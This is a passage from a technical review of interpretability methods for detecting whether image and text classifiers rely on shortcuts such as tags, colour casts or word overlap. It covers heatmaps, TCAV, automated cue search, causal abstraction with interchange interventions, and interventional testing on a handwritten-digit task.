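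That cannot be the whole explanation, because TCAV does not use locations in the picture and it also detected blur poorly, even when the inspector tested for blur specifically. It detected the tag and the stripes when tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But when the inspector tested only the concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean models.

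Another method cuts pictures into segments and uses those as concepts, so that the inspector doesn't have to think of any. In Adebayo and colleagues' trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of pictures, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

Influence functions did respond to all three cues. When the test picture contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training pictures contained it too. But the inspector has to pick a test picture with the cue and then notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common, which is hard for someone who hasn't thought of blur as a possible cue.

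Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, told |
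|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made unwarned participants more cautious about the shortcut model, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues do not count it as a rejection. Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the model.

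### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They replaced the human inspector with a classifier trained to predict, from a single explanation, whether it came from a shortcut model or a clean one. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of new models, where 0.5 is chance. This comes close to testing the discrimination premise directly.

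They used three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and faint noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier on 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues for two collections of shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered scenes) |
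|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The classifier often succeeded even on pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. With heatmaps from 3dshapes, it was right on at least 98% of these pictures.

The two papers differ on what a high similarity score shows. Adebayo and colleagues treat high similarity between the two models' heatmaps as a sign that the method gives no warning. Cardozo and colleagues computed the same similarity for 3dshapes pictures without the cue and got 0.81 to 0.85, which is high on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, yet their classifier distinguished the two models' heatmaps almost perfectly. They also tested the older measure on artificial heatmaps made of pure noise. In the known-cue comparison, these useless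 heatmaps scored 0.965, close to the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The classifier's accuracy on the noise heatmaps was 0.51.

Cardozo and colleagues are right on this point, because two heatmaps can look alike and still differ systematically. But they accept that people often cannot see the difference, so their result is compatible with the user study if the heatmaps contain information that human inspectors cannot use.

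A trained classifier does not solve the inspector's problem either. It learned from the heatmaps of 140 models, each labelled by whether it relied on a given cue, and someone facing an unsuspected shortcut has no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, so the scores do not show whether a classifier trained to detect reliance on stripes would also detect reliance on noise. The classifier may also have picked up some side effect of training on altered pictures that helps it identify the models but is unrelated to how they answer.

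### Searching texts for candidate cues

Instead of waiting for someone to notice a cue, an inspector can generate many candidates and test them all. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers. Their main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

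1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false of any text, such as "the two sentences share more than two words".
2. A program runs the patterns over 5,000 texts. It keeps those that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, and that do so again on texts held back for this purpose.
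3. The program picks out texts where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If a model relies on the pattern, it will wrongly give the associated label more often here than on texts without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label. The pattern counts as one the model uses if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

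Step 3 separates the cue from the correct answer, which ordinary test data seldom do. But texts with the pattern may differ from other texts in other ways too, so a high error rate on them does not prove that the pattern causes the errors. Step 4 addresses this by changing the text itself.

The first two steps narrowed 625 candidate patterns to ten. All ten passed step 3 for both classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa. Step 4 confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For BERT, removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered the probability of "implies" by 15.0 points, and removing negations from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. A human reviewer checked 100 rewritten texts from this task and the next, and judged that the original label was still correct for 94.

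Retraining supported the conclusion that BERT had used the confirmed patterns as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained it with a method that discourages the use of those patterns. Its accuracy on HANS, a test designed so that relying on word overlap leads to wrong answers, rose from about 52% to 65%.

However, other researchers had already documented the overlap and negation biases. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because they could check the results against these known biases. GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of them, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the procedure can find something nobody has thought of.

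In a second task, detecting toxic comments, step 4 confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers. Six of the patterns contained words for religious, ethnic or other groups. Together, these covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search that ranked single words found only insults and none of the eight identities.

The rewrites usually removed several patterns at once, so the measured drops overstate the effect of each one. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

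The largest drop, 66.8 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot". This proves that the classifier uses insults, but not that it has learned a shortcut, because insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same argument about film reviews, where step 4 confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test. Those patterns were words such as "excellent", which express what the classifier is supposed to detect. Whether a confirmed cue is a shortcut still depends on the intended structure someone has stated.

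### Sorting heatmaps and generating counterexamples

Candidate cues for pictures are harder to write as lines of code. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the copyright tag, used a method called SpRAy that groups similar heatmaps across a whole dataset. The inspector can then look at a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps and decide whether each group reflects a valid way of answering.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets with strong shortcuts. One contained pictures of tissue samples from two hospitals, and the pictures from each hospital had a different colour cast. In the more extreme version of this dataset, a network scored 99.0% on validation pictures but 55.3% on a test set in which colour no longer predicted cancer.

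SpRAy sorted the pictures almost perfectly when the cue was a bright or dark background behind a coloured square. It did much worse on portraits where the opacity of a watermark was correlated with smiling. Only 20% of the pictures in one of the small groups it identified in that test had the right label. The researchers could not get any usable groups when the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's sex.

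Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find two cues they had not planned, a black bar across some tissue pictures and the background colour in portraits, so the method can reveal unexpected cues. But the good results took a lot of tuning by people who knew what the groups should look like, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat them. They also could not judge the method by its heatmaps, because clear heatmaps sometimes gave poor groups and unclear ones sometimes gave good groups.

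Bender and colleagues use a different approach, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A generator edits each training picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the edited picture with the original and decides whether the property that matters has really changed. Suppose the generator changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person is still not smiling, so the edited picture keeps the old label and joins the training data as a counterexample. The researchers then retrain the classifier.

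The teacher needs to know the task but doesn't need to know the cue. The edited pictures can also show things a heatmap cannot. In one dataset, the classifier had to tell early ovarian follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger. Before the correction, the generator changed the classifier's answer by changing the follicle's size. Afterwards, it had to change the cells inside. A heatmap that was bright over the whole follicle could have fitted either rule.

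The table gives the average accuracy over four groups of pictures, one for each combination of class and cue. The last column gives the results when Bender and colleagues used three other generators.

| Task | Cue | Before correction | After, with the main generator | After, with three other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 94.5 | 51.1, 51.1, 88.1 |
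| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 79.6 | 79.4, 62.1, 60.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 79.1 | Not tested |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 78.7 | 55.3, 48.4, 50.8 |
| Type of follicle | Size | 65.9 | 83.9 | Not tested |

The gains are large, but in most of the experiments the teacher was a network trained on data without the misleading correlation, which real inspectors would not have. A human teacher also improved the classifier on the squares. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not merely from the extra pictures.

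In Delzer and Bender's comparison of correction methods, this method scored highest in six of nine settings. In another setting, a milder version of the tissue task, accuracy after correction was 75.4%. Delzer and Bender also wrote the earlier paper, and the corrected scores for the five tasks above are identical in both, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

### What a clean search is worth

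If a search turns up a cue, the inspector can edit the cue and see whether the answer changes, as with the copyright tag, so a false lead wastes only some time. If the search finds nothing, the inspector has no cue to edit. The strength of this evidence that there is no shortcut then depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

A negative result can be weak evidence that a model does not use a pattern, as one of Ravuru and Srivastava's tests shows. The tenth MNLI pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had the strongest association with its label of the ten patterns, but step 4 did not confirm it for either classifier. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradicts" by an average of 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negations did. But there were only 27 usable texts, compared with 421 for negations, and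 the drop was not statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only 34% of the time. If BERT was equally likely to use the pattern or not before the test, the negative result raises the probability that it does not use the pattern from 0.5 to only about 0.6.

The search for candidates has the same weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on pairs of chatbot answers, one preferred and one rejected. None of the 95 candidates survived in the part of the data about following precise instructions. They say they cannot tell whether these data contain no surface cues or only cues that their lines of code cannot express. The method cannot detect topic or style, for example.

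An average detection rate can hide this kind of gap. Suppose an inspector gives a model an even chance of having a shortcut, and thinks it equally likely to be a visible object, like the tag, or something diffuse, like the blur. The search would find an object with probability 0.9 and a diffuse cue with probability 0.1, and follow-up tests remove any false alarms. The probabilities of a clean search are then:

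- no shortcut: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- an object: 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025
- a diffuse cue: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225

These add up to 0.75, so a clean search raises the probability that the model has no shortcut from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If the model does have a shortcut, the probability that it is diffuse is now 0.9. Running the same search on more pictures would therefore add little evidence, while a search that can detect blur would add a lot.

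Inspectors can plant shortcuts to estimate how often a method detects them, but the estimates hold only for similar cues. Adebayo and colleagues' shortcut models changed their answer more than 85% of the time when the cue appeared, and a model that relies on a cue only slightly may be much harder to catch. Inspectors can also plant only cues they have thought of. Detection also depends heavily on the tool. Two of Bender and colleagues' four generators brought no improvement on the squares, although the classifier was relying almost entirely on the background.

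## Mapping a network onto a high-level algorithm

Searching for shortcuts one at a time can never cover all of them. A more ambitious approach is to show that the network carries out the intended algorithm. If its internal states follow the algorithm's steps, the network is unlikely to be using a shortcut, even one that nobody has thought of.

### What a probe can read

The simplest way to look for these steps is to use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from a network's internal state. If a probe can predict from the state whether a digit is red, the state contains information about color.

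But the network may not use that information. Suppose the one-line classifier stores shape and hue as two numbers before computing its score, and a = 1. Hue then has no effect on the answer, yet a probe can read the hue of recoloured pictures from the second number every time. A probe tests only the first of the three conditions that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state can sometimes be wrong about the property.

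Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe could still predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

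This is possible because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A sentence with "awful" still produces a different state from one with "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference by itself.

### Swapping one step of a computation

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its internal state and see what happens to the answer. They begin by writing the algorithm as a high-level model, the diagram of named variables. Geiger and colleagues use a task with which psychologists test abstract reasoning in children and animals. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs match or both differ:

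(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, L and R. L is true if x₁ and x₂ match, R is true if x₃ and x₄ match, and the answer is true if L and R are equal. An alignment map then matches each variable to the part of the network's internal state that stands for it.

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They replace the part of the base's state that stands for one variable with the same part of the source's state, then let the network finish the base run. The table shows what the algorithm predicts when L is replaced.

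| Run | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source: D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
| Base with L from the source | false | false | true |

Both inputs normally give "false", so the network cannot produce the predicted "true" by copying the answer from either run. A "true" answer therefore suggests that the replaced part held the comparison of x₁ with x₂, and that the network later combines it with the other comparison. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the high-level model's prediction.

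Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network in which this works exactly. Each input is 0 or 1. Two neurons in the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and two more do the same for x₃ and x₄. The first two neurons are equal only when x₁ and x₂ match, so the alignment map can compute L from them. The base (1, 1, 1, 0) produces the state (0, 0, 1, 0), and the source (1, 0, 1, 1) produces (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying the first two values from the source state into the base state gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the state for two mismatched pairs, and the network outputs "true".

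In a network trained on this task, earlier researchers found no sets of neurons that matched L and R, but found a match after rotating the layer's values. Rotation can help when a variable is spread across several neurons. For example, if true is +1 and false is −1, one neuron might hold L + R and another L − R. Neither neuron holds L by itself, but half of their sum is L.

Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations. It leaves the network unchanged and uses gradient descent to adjust the alignment map until swaps produce the predicted answers. This trains the map on the same answers that are supposed to be evidence about the network, so a flexible enough map might learn to produce them itself.

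### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that there is no limit to how far this can go. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's state, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list. This is true of texts and digital images.
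- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network give it.
- The network is large enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. No two inputs share a state, so the state identifies the input. Because there are countably many states and uncountably many real numbers, each input can be encoded as its own real number. The map can therefore place this number in every slot, including the slots for L and R. The number determines the value that the algorithm would give to each variable.

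A swap then creates a mixture of codes that no input produces, such as the code for D, E, F, F in the slot for L and the code for A, A, B, C everywhere else. The map has to turn this mixture back into a state of the network, but nothing about the network determines which state. The proof uses an unused state from which the network outputs "true", because the algorithm predicts that answer, and handles every other possible swap in the same way. The resulting map is a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions. The network contributes only a different state for each input and some state that leads to each answer.

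A network that uses a shortcut solves the task on data where the shortcut always gives the right answer. If the other assumptions hold, an unrestricted map can fit that network perfectly to the intended algorithm. That fit would not show what the network relies on, so the dependence premise fails.

### High scores for networks that cannot do the task

The theorem proves that such maps exist, but not that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained a small network to more than 99% accuracy on the matching task and tried three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used individual neurons. The second was linear and could only rotate or reflect a layer's values. The most flexible was a nonlinear, invertible neural network.

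Interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. When the researchers then tried an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80% for the algorithm that computes L and R.

A repeat of the experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to say whom Kristi gives it to. The algorithm uses one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a nonlinear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. After training, the fit was worse for the two smallest models, possibly because their internal states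 had become too similar across inputs for the map to separate them.

The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but these results show that a network that cannot do the task at all can still get a high score for following an algorithm that solves it.

One algorithm for the matching task copies x₁ into an intermediate variable and computes the answer from there in a single step. It did not fit, scoring about 50% with all three kinds of map. Since x₁ seemed to be recoverable from the network's states, Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small. Geiger and colleagues see this difficulty as a sign of how contrived the necessary maps are. However, with the more natural algorithm, which an inspector would be more likely to test, a map scored over 80% even on an untrained network.

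### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, whose score did depend on what the model had learned. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began.

Whether the restriction is justified depends on how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues list many variables that researchers have looked for with linear maps, including sentiment, syntax and facts. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a nonlinear representation. But researchers did find nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks recorded each symbol in a vector's direction and its position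 in the vector's size, which a linear map would miss.

The drop in the third layer of Sutter and colleagues' network is ambiguous for the same reason. The network might have stored L and R there in a nonlinear form, or it might already have combined them into an answer. The nonlinear map's high score doesn't show which, because such maps also score well on untrained networks. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. Researchers who used probes argued over the same question and never resolved it.

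Linear maps do not solve the problem of shortcuts either. Take the one-line classifier with a = 0.2, which mostly uses hue, and suppose again that it stores shape and hue as two numbers. The high-level model has a single variable, "shape", which determines the answer. If the alignment map assigns "shape" to the first number, the mapping fails, as it should. For a picture with s = h = 1, replacing s with −1 gives a score of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so the answer does not change.

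But a search for the best linear map would pick the combination 0.2s + 0.8h, which is the classifier's score. Swapping this combination always produces the source's answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100% on pictures where shape and hue agree. The inspector would then label something "shape" that is mostly hue. As with the neuron for "doctor" or "male", the inspector needs inputs on which the two readings disagree to correct the label.

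### Unfamiliar inputs and untrained networks

Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it, since a map that has memorised its examples will fail such a test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored poorly.

Testing the map on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because the score of over 80% on the untrained network came from swaps that the researchers had kept out of the map's training. A random split has the same weakness here as it does when people use it to test a network.

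Geiger and colleagues cite research in which using linear maps to locate a model's causal variables helped to predict how well the model would do on variants of its task. For example, a model that has to decide whether a price lies between two numbers should do so in Turkish lira as well as in Canadian dollars.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and requiring the trained one to do better. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made others much smaller. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the nonlinear maps would rightly fail this test, because they were already perfect on the untrained network. Researchers can also compare the network with a partly trained version to find out when a result arises, or randomise only one block of its layers to find out where.

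The paper calls the comparison with a randomised network a low bar. This comparison helps to check dependence but not discrimination, because the trained network could have learned the shortcut. To check discrimination, the inspector would also have to try fitting the intended algorithm to a network with a planted shortcut.

### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem long before neural networks were common. They argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind. In response, they accept a permissive definition of implementation but deny that every true claim of implementation explains a system's behaviour.

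They give the example of a circuit for the matching task that has two parts. One computes L, but nothing uses the result. The other computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step. A suitable map still fits this circuit to the algorithm with L and R, because R is true exactly when L equals the answer. But to set L to true, the researcher has to change the stored value and also replace the part that computes the answer with one that looks only at x₃ and x₄. The intervention has the predicted effect only because the researcher has rebuilt the circuit.

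*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. Ordinary mappings only have to give the right results under interventions. The stricter standard also requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to particular components of the low-level system. In the circuit above, no component compares x₃ with x₄ alone. The paper leaves open how often typical mappings would meet the standard.

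Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by computing L and R, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows. A mapping supports such predictions only if it uses parts that are native to how the system works, so that new objects affect the same variables. Geiger and colleagues think this may partly justify restricting mappings to linear ones, but they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

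This explains what is wrong with a lookup table, which makes no predictions about new inputs. But an inspector still has to try a mapping on new inputs to recognise whether it is native, so this cannot replace a test of the transfer premise, though it can suggest which inputs to try.

### Several algorithms in one network

Simple maps can also fit more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

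The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every set of neurons. Both candidate algorithms they tested had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and each could be mapped onto several different places in the network. They also searched in the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone and then for interpretations of those parts. Many parts qualified, and each had several valid interpretations. Allowing only linear maps would not remove this ambiguity, because the search for the two algorithms already used sets of neurons, which are a special case of linear maps.

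*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of such ambiguity. The main problem for probes and attributions is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. Restricting the form of the explanation helps with this. The main problem for methods that intervene on a network is overdetermination, where several pathways could each produce the answer, so the network may bypass the one being examined. More targeted interventions help in that case.

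Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that works. The two XOR algorithms are not a problem for ruling out shortcuts, because both are correct. But even if the intended algorithm gets a perfect score, a shortcut might fit just as well. An inspector who suspects a particular shortcut should write it as a high-level model, fit it in the same way, and compare it with the intended algorithm on swaps where the two predict different answers.

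### Finding the inputs on which a mapping holds

Many mappings score between chance and perfect. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find which inputs a mapping works for. The method swaps states between two inputs in both directions and links the inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. It then looks for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

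They first tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model they had trained to judge whether a statement of the form "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" was true. The model was 99.7% accurate. At one location in the network, a mapping for the final answer scored about 0.78. The method separated the inputs where o₁ and o₂ were both true from the rest. For the rest, the answer is o₃, so a location that holds only o₃ seems to hold the answer.

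The score of 0.78 is close to what this account implies. Suppose the location holds only o₃, and each condition is true half the time, independently of the others. A swap then gives the wrong answer only if the source's o₃ is false and exactly one of the two inputs has both o₁ and o₂ true. This happens with probability 0.5 × (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.19, so the expected score is about 0.81.

Li and colleagues applied the method again to "o₁ and o₂", working back from the answer to the whole algorithm. They conclude that the model computes "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" and not the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". The XOR experiment is a reason for caution, because finding one algorithm in that network did not rule out another.

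The method can also show where a model may be using a different rule. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model, lists of ten statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and then asked who had filled a cup. They tested whether the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. The mapping worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. The model was more than 98% accurate on the task, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

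High scores within a group can be misleading, however. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that holds the language spoken in a city. The mapping scored only 14.3% overall, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language between two such cities should change nothing, so even a part with no information about language would pass. The mapping mostly failed on swaps between cities with different languages, which are the informative ones. Li and colleagues also conclude that it does not capture language in general.

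The method also first discards inputs that the model gets wrong, so that failures at the task are not confused with failures of the mapping. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but a shortcut often shows up in wrong answers. For the one-line classifier with a = 0.2, this step would discard every picture in which shape and hue disagree.

### Testing the measures on known systems

Researchers seldom know which algorithm a trained network follows, so it is hard to tell how well interchange intervention accuracy works. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. They include gas particles that obey a gas law, populations of predators and prey, and an old microprocessor simulated down to its transistors. For each system, the researchers built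 a correct high-level model and map by hand, along with faulty versions. They then tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the correct versions from the faulty ones.

Measures based on causal abstraction, which compare the network with the algorithm under interventions, were the most reliable. But in six further experiments, each with a subtle fault, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the faults. One weakness is that it checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in the intermediate variables.

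The researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six faults. It intervenes on several variables at once and scrambles the parts of the system that the map leaves out. If the explanation is right that those parts are irrelevant, scrambling them should have no effect. Without the scrambling, the measure missed two of the faults.

The scrambling step helps find shortcuts, which may run through parts that the map leaves out. When a = 0.6, swapping the one-line classifier's stored shape always gives the answer predicted by "it decides by shape", but scrambling the stored hue shows that hue still matters. For the first digit, a hue of −2 gives a score of 0.6 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and the answer flips. But no picture has a hue of −2, so the step can flag behavior in states that never occur in practice. Méloux and colleagues saw a similar effect in one experiment, where scrambling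 made the correct explanation look worse and the faulty one harder to pick out.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the faults, but rare errors require more. In one test, a transformer ranked the numbers in a list, and the faulty explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. This happens one time in 15 for a list of 15 numbers, and the researchers calculated that detecting the fault with 95% probability takes about 38 interventions. At the same rate, detecting a shortcut that departs from the intended algorithm on one input in a thousand would take about 2,500 random interventions.

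The causal abstraction error tests a map that someone has already chosen, and the researchers chose every map in this benchmark by hand, knowing the correct explanation. They acknowledge that someone could still contrive a map complex enough to pass.

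## Interventions that separate the intended rule from a shortcut

Random interventions are a slow way to find a rare difference between a network and the algorithm it is supposed to follow. An inspector who has written down the intended rule and its rivals can work out where they disagree and test the network there. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure that also determines when to stop testing. It aims to use the interventions already run to establish what the network would do under interventions that have not been run. That would support both the discrimination and transfer premises.

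### Three digits and a pointer

Their task uses pictures of three handwritten digits. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. One digit is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two if it is small and the right if it is large. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small. If the pointer is a 7, with a 2 on the left and a 9 on the right, the 7 selects the 9 and the answer is 1.

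Each digit also has a hue between 0 (green) and 1 (red). In the main training set, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can use hue instead of shape, as the one-line classifier could.

Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on up to 60,000 of these pictures, and the classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The classifiers' answers differed from the shape rule on 26% of these edits. The shape rule and the hue rule disagree on only 26.6% of the edits, partly because many edits, such as those to a digit the pointer does not select, leave the correct answer unchanged under any rule. The classifiers had therefore learned the hue rule almost perfectly.

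The training was repeated with some digits in random colors. The table shows how often the answers on edited images differed from those the shape rule gives.

| Training pictures | Hue always matches size | 1 digit in 100 has a random hue | 1 digit in 10 has a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

More data helped only when it included digits whose hue did not match their size. With 60,000 pictures, the held-out errors were 0.0%, 0.1% and 0.4% from left to right, so the classifiers with the lowest held-out errors did worst on the edits.

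### What more data cannot settle

The first column of the table illustrates a theorem. Let P and Q be two rules that give the same answers on everything the data can contain, and let d(P, Q) be the share of allowed interventions on which they differ. Someone studies the data and settles on a rule G. On any intervention where P and Q give different answers, G has to differ from at least one of them, so

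d(G, P) + d(G, Q) ≥ d(P, Q)

At least one of the two terms on the left is therefore ½·d(P, Q) or more. The data look the same whether the truth is P or Q, so they can't help anyone choose a G that avoids the larger error. Taking the two rules that differ most gives the theorem:

worst-case expected error ≥ ½ × the largest d(P, Q) among rules that fit the data

This bound depends only on which combinations of shape and hue the data include, not on the number of pictures. In a simpler version of the task, where the ink is pure red or pure green, the shape and colour rules disagree on half of all single edits. Any rule inferred from matched pictures will therefore be wrong on at least a quarter of the edits if the true rule is whichever of the two it agrees with less.

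This is a worst-case result, so someone who knows that networks tend to learn the easier cue can still reasonably guess that this one uses hue. But that knowledge comes from other networks, and more matched pictures would add nothing to it.

### Choosing the next edit

The procedure, which Khanzadeh and colleagues call interventional separation selection, has four steps:

1. List every hypothesis about the network that fits the observed data.
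2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two of the remaining hypotheses predict different answers.
3. Run it on the network and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the hypotheses that remain.

The cost measures how far an intervention departs from the original picture. In the red-and-green version, recolouring a digit costs 1 and so does swapping it. The hypotheses there concern how the network judges each digit's size, and there are four possibilities:

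| What the network uses | Small green | Small red | Large green | Large red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | small | small | large | large |
| Colour | small | large | small | large |
| Both must indicate "large" | small | small | small | large |
| Either can indicate "large" | small | large | large | large |

The observed pictures contain only small green digits and large red digits, and all four rows agree on these. With three digits, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 hypotheses.

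Suppose the picture has a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right, and the network answers 1. The inspector recolours the 9 green. The answer stays 1 if the network uses shape or if either cue is enough, and otherwise becomes 0. Either result leaves 32 hypotheses. Replacing the 9 with a small red digit halves the list again and shows how the network judges the digit on the right.

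The same two edits work on the pointer. If the network treats the edited pointer as small, it selects the 2 and answers 0. That leaves four hypotheses, all about the left digit. To test them, the inspector has to edit the left digit and also change the pointer to select it, so each intervention takes two edits. Two such interventions leave one hypothesis.

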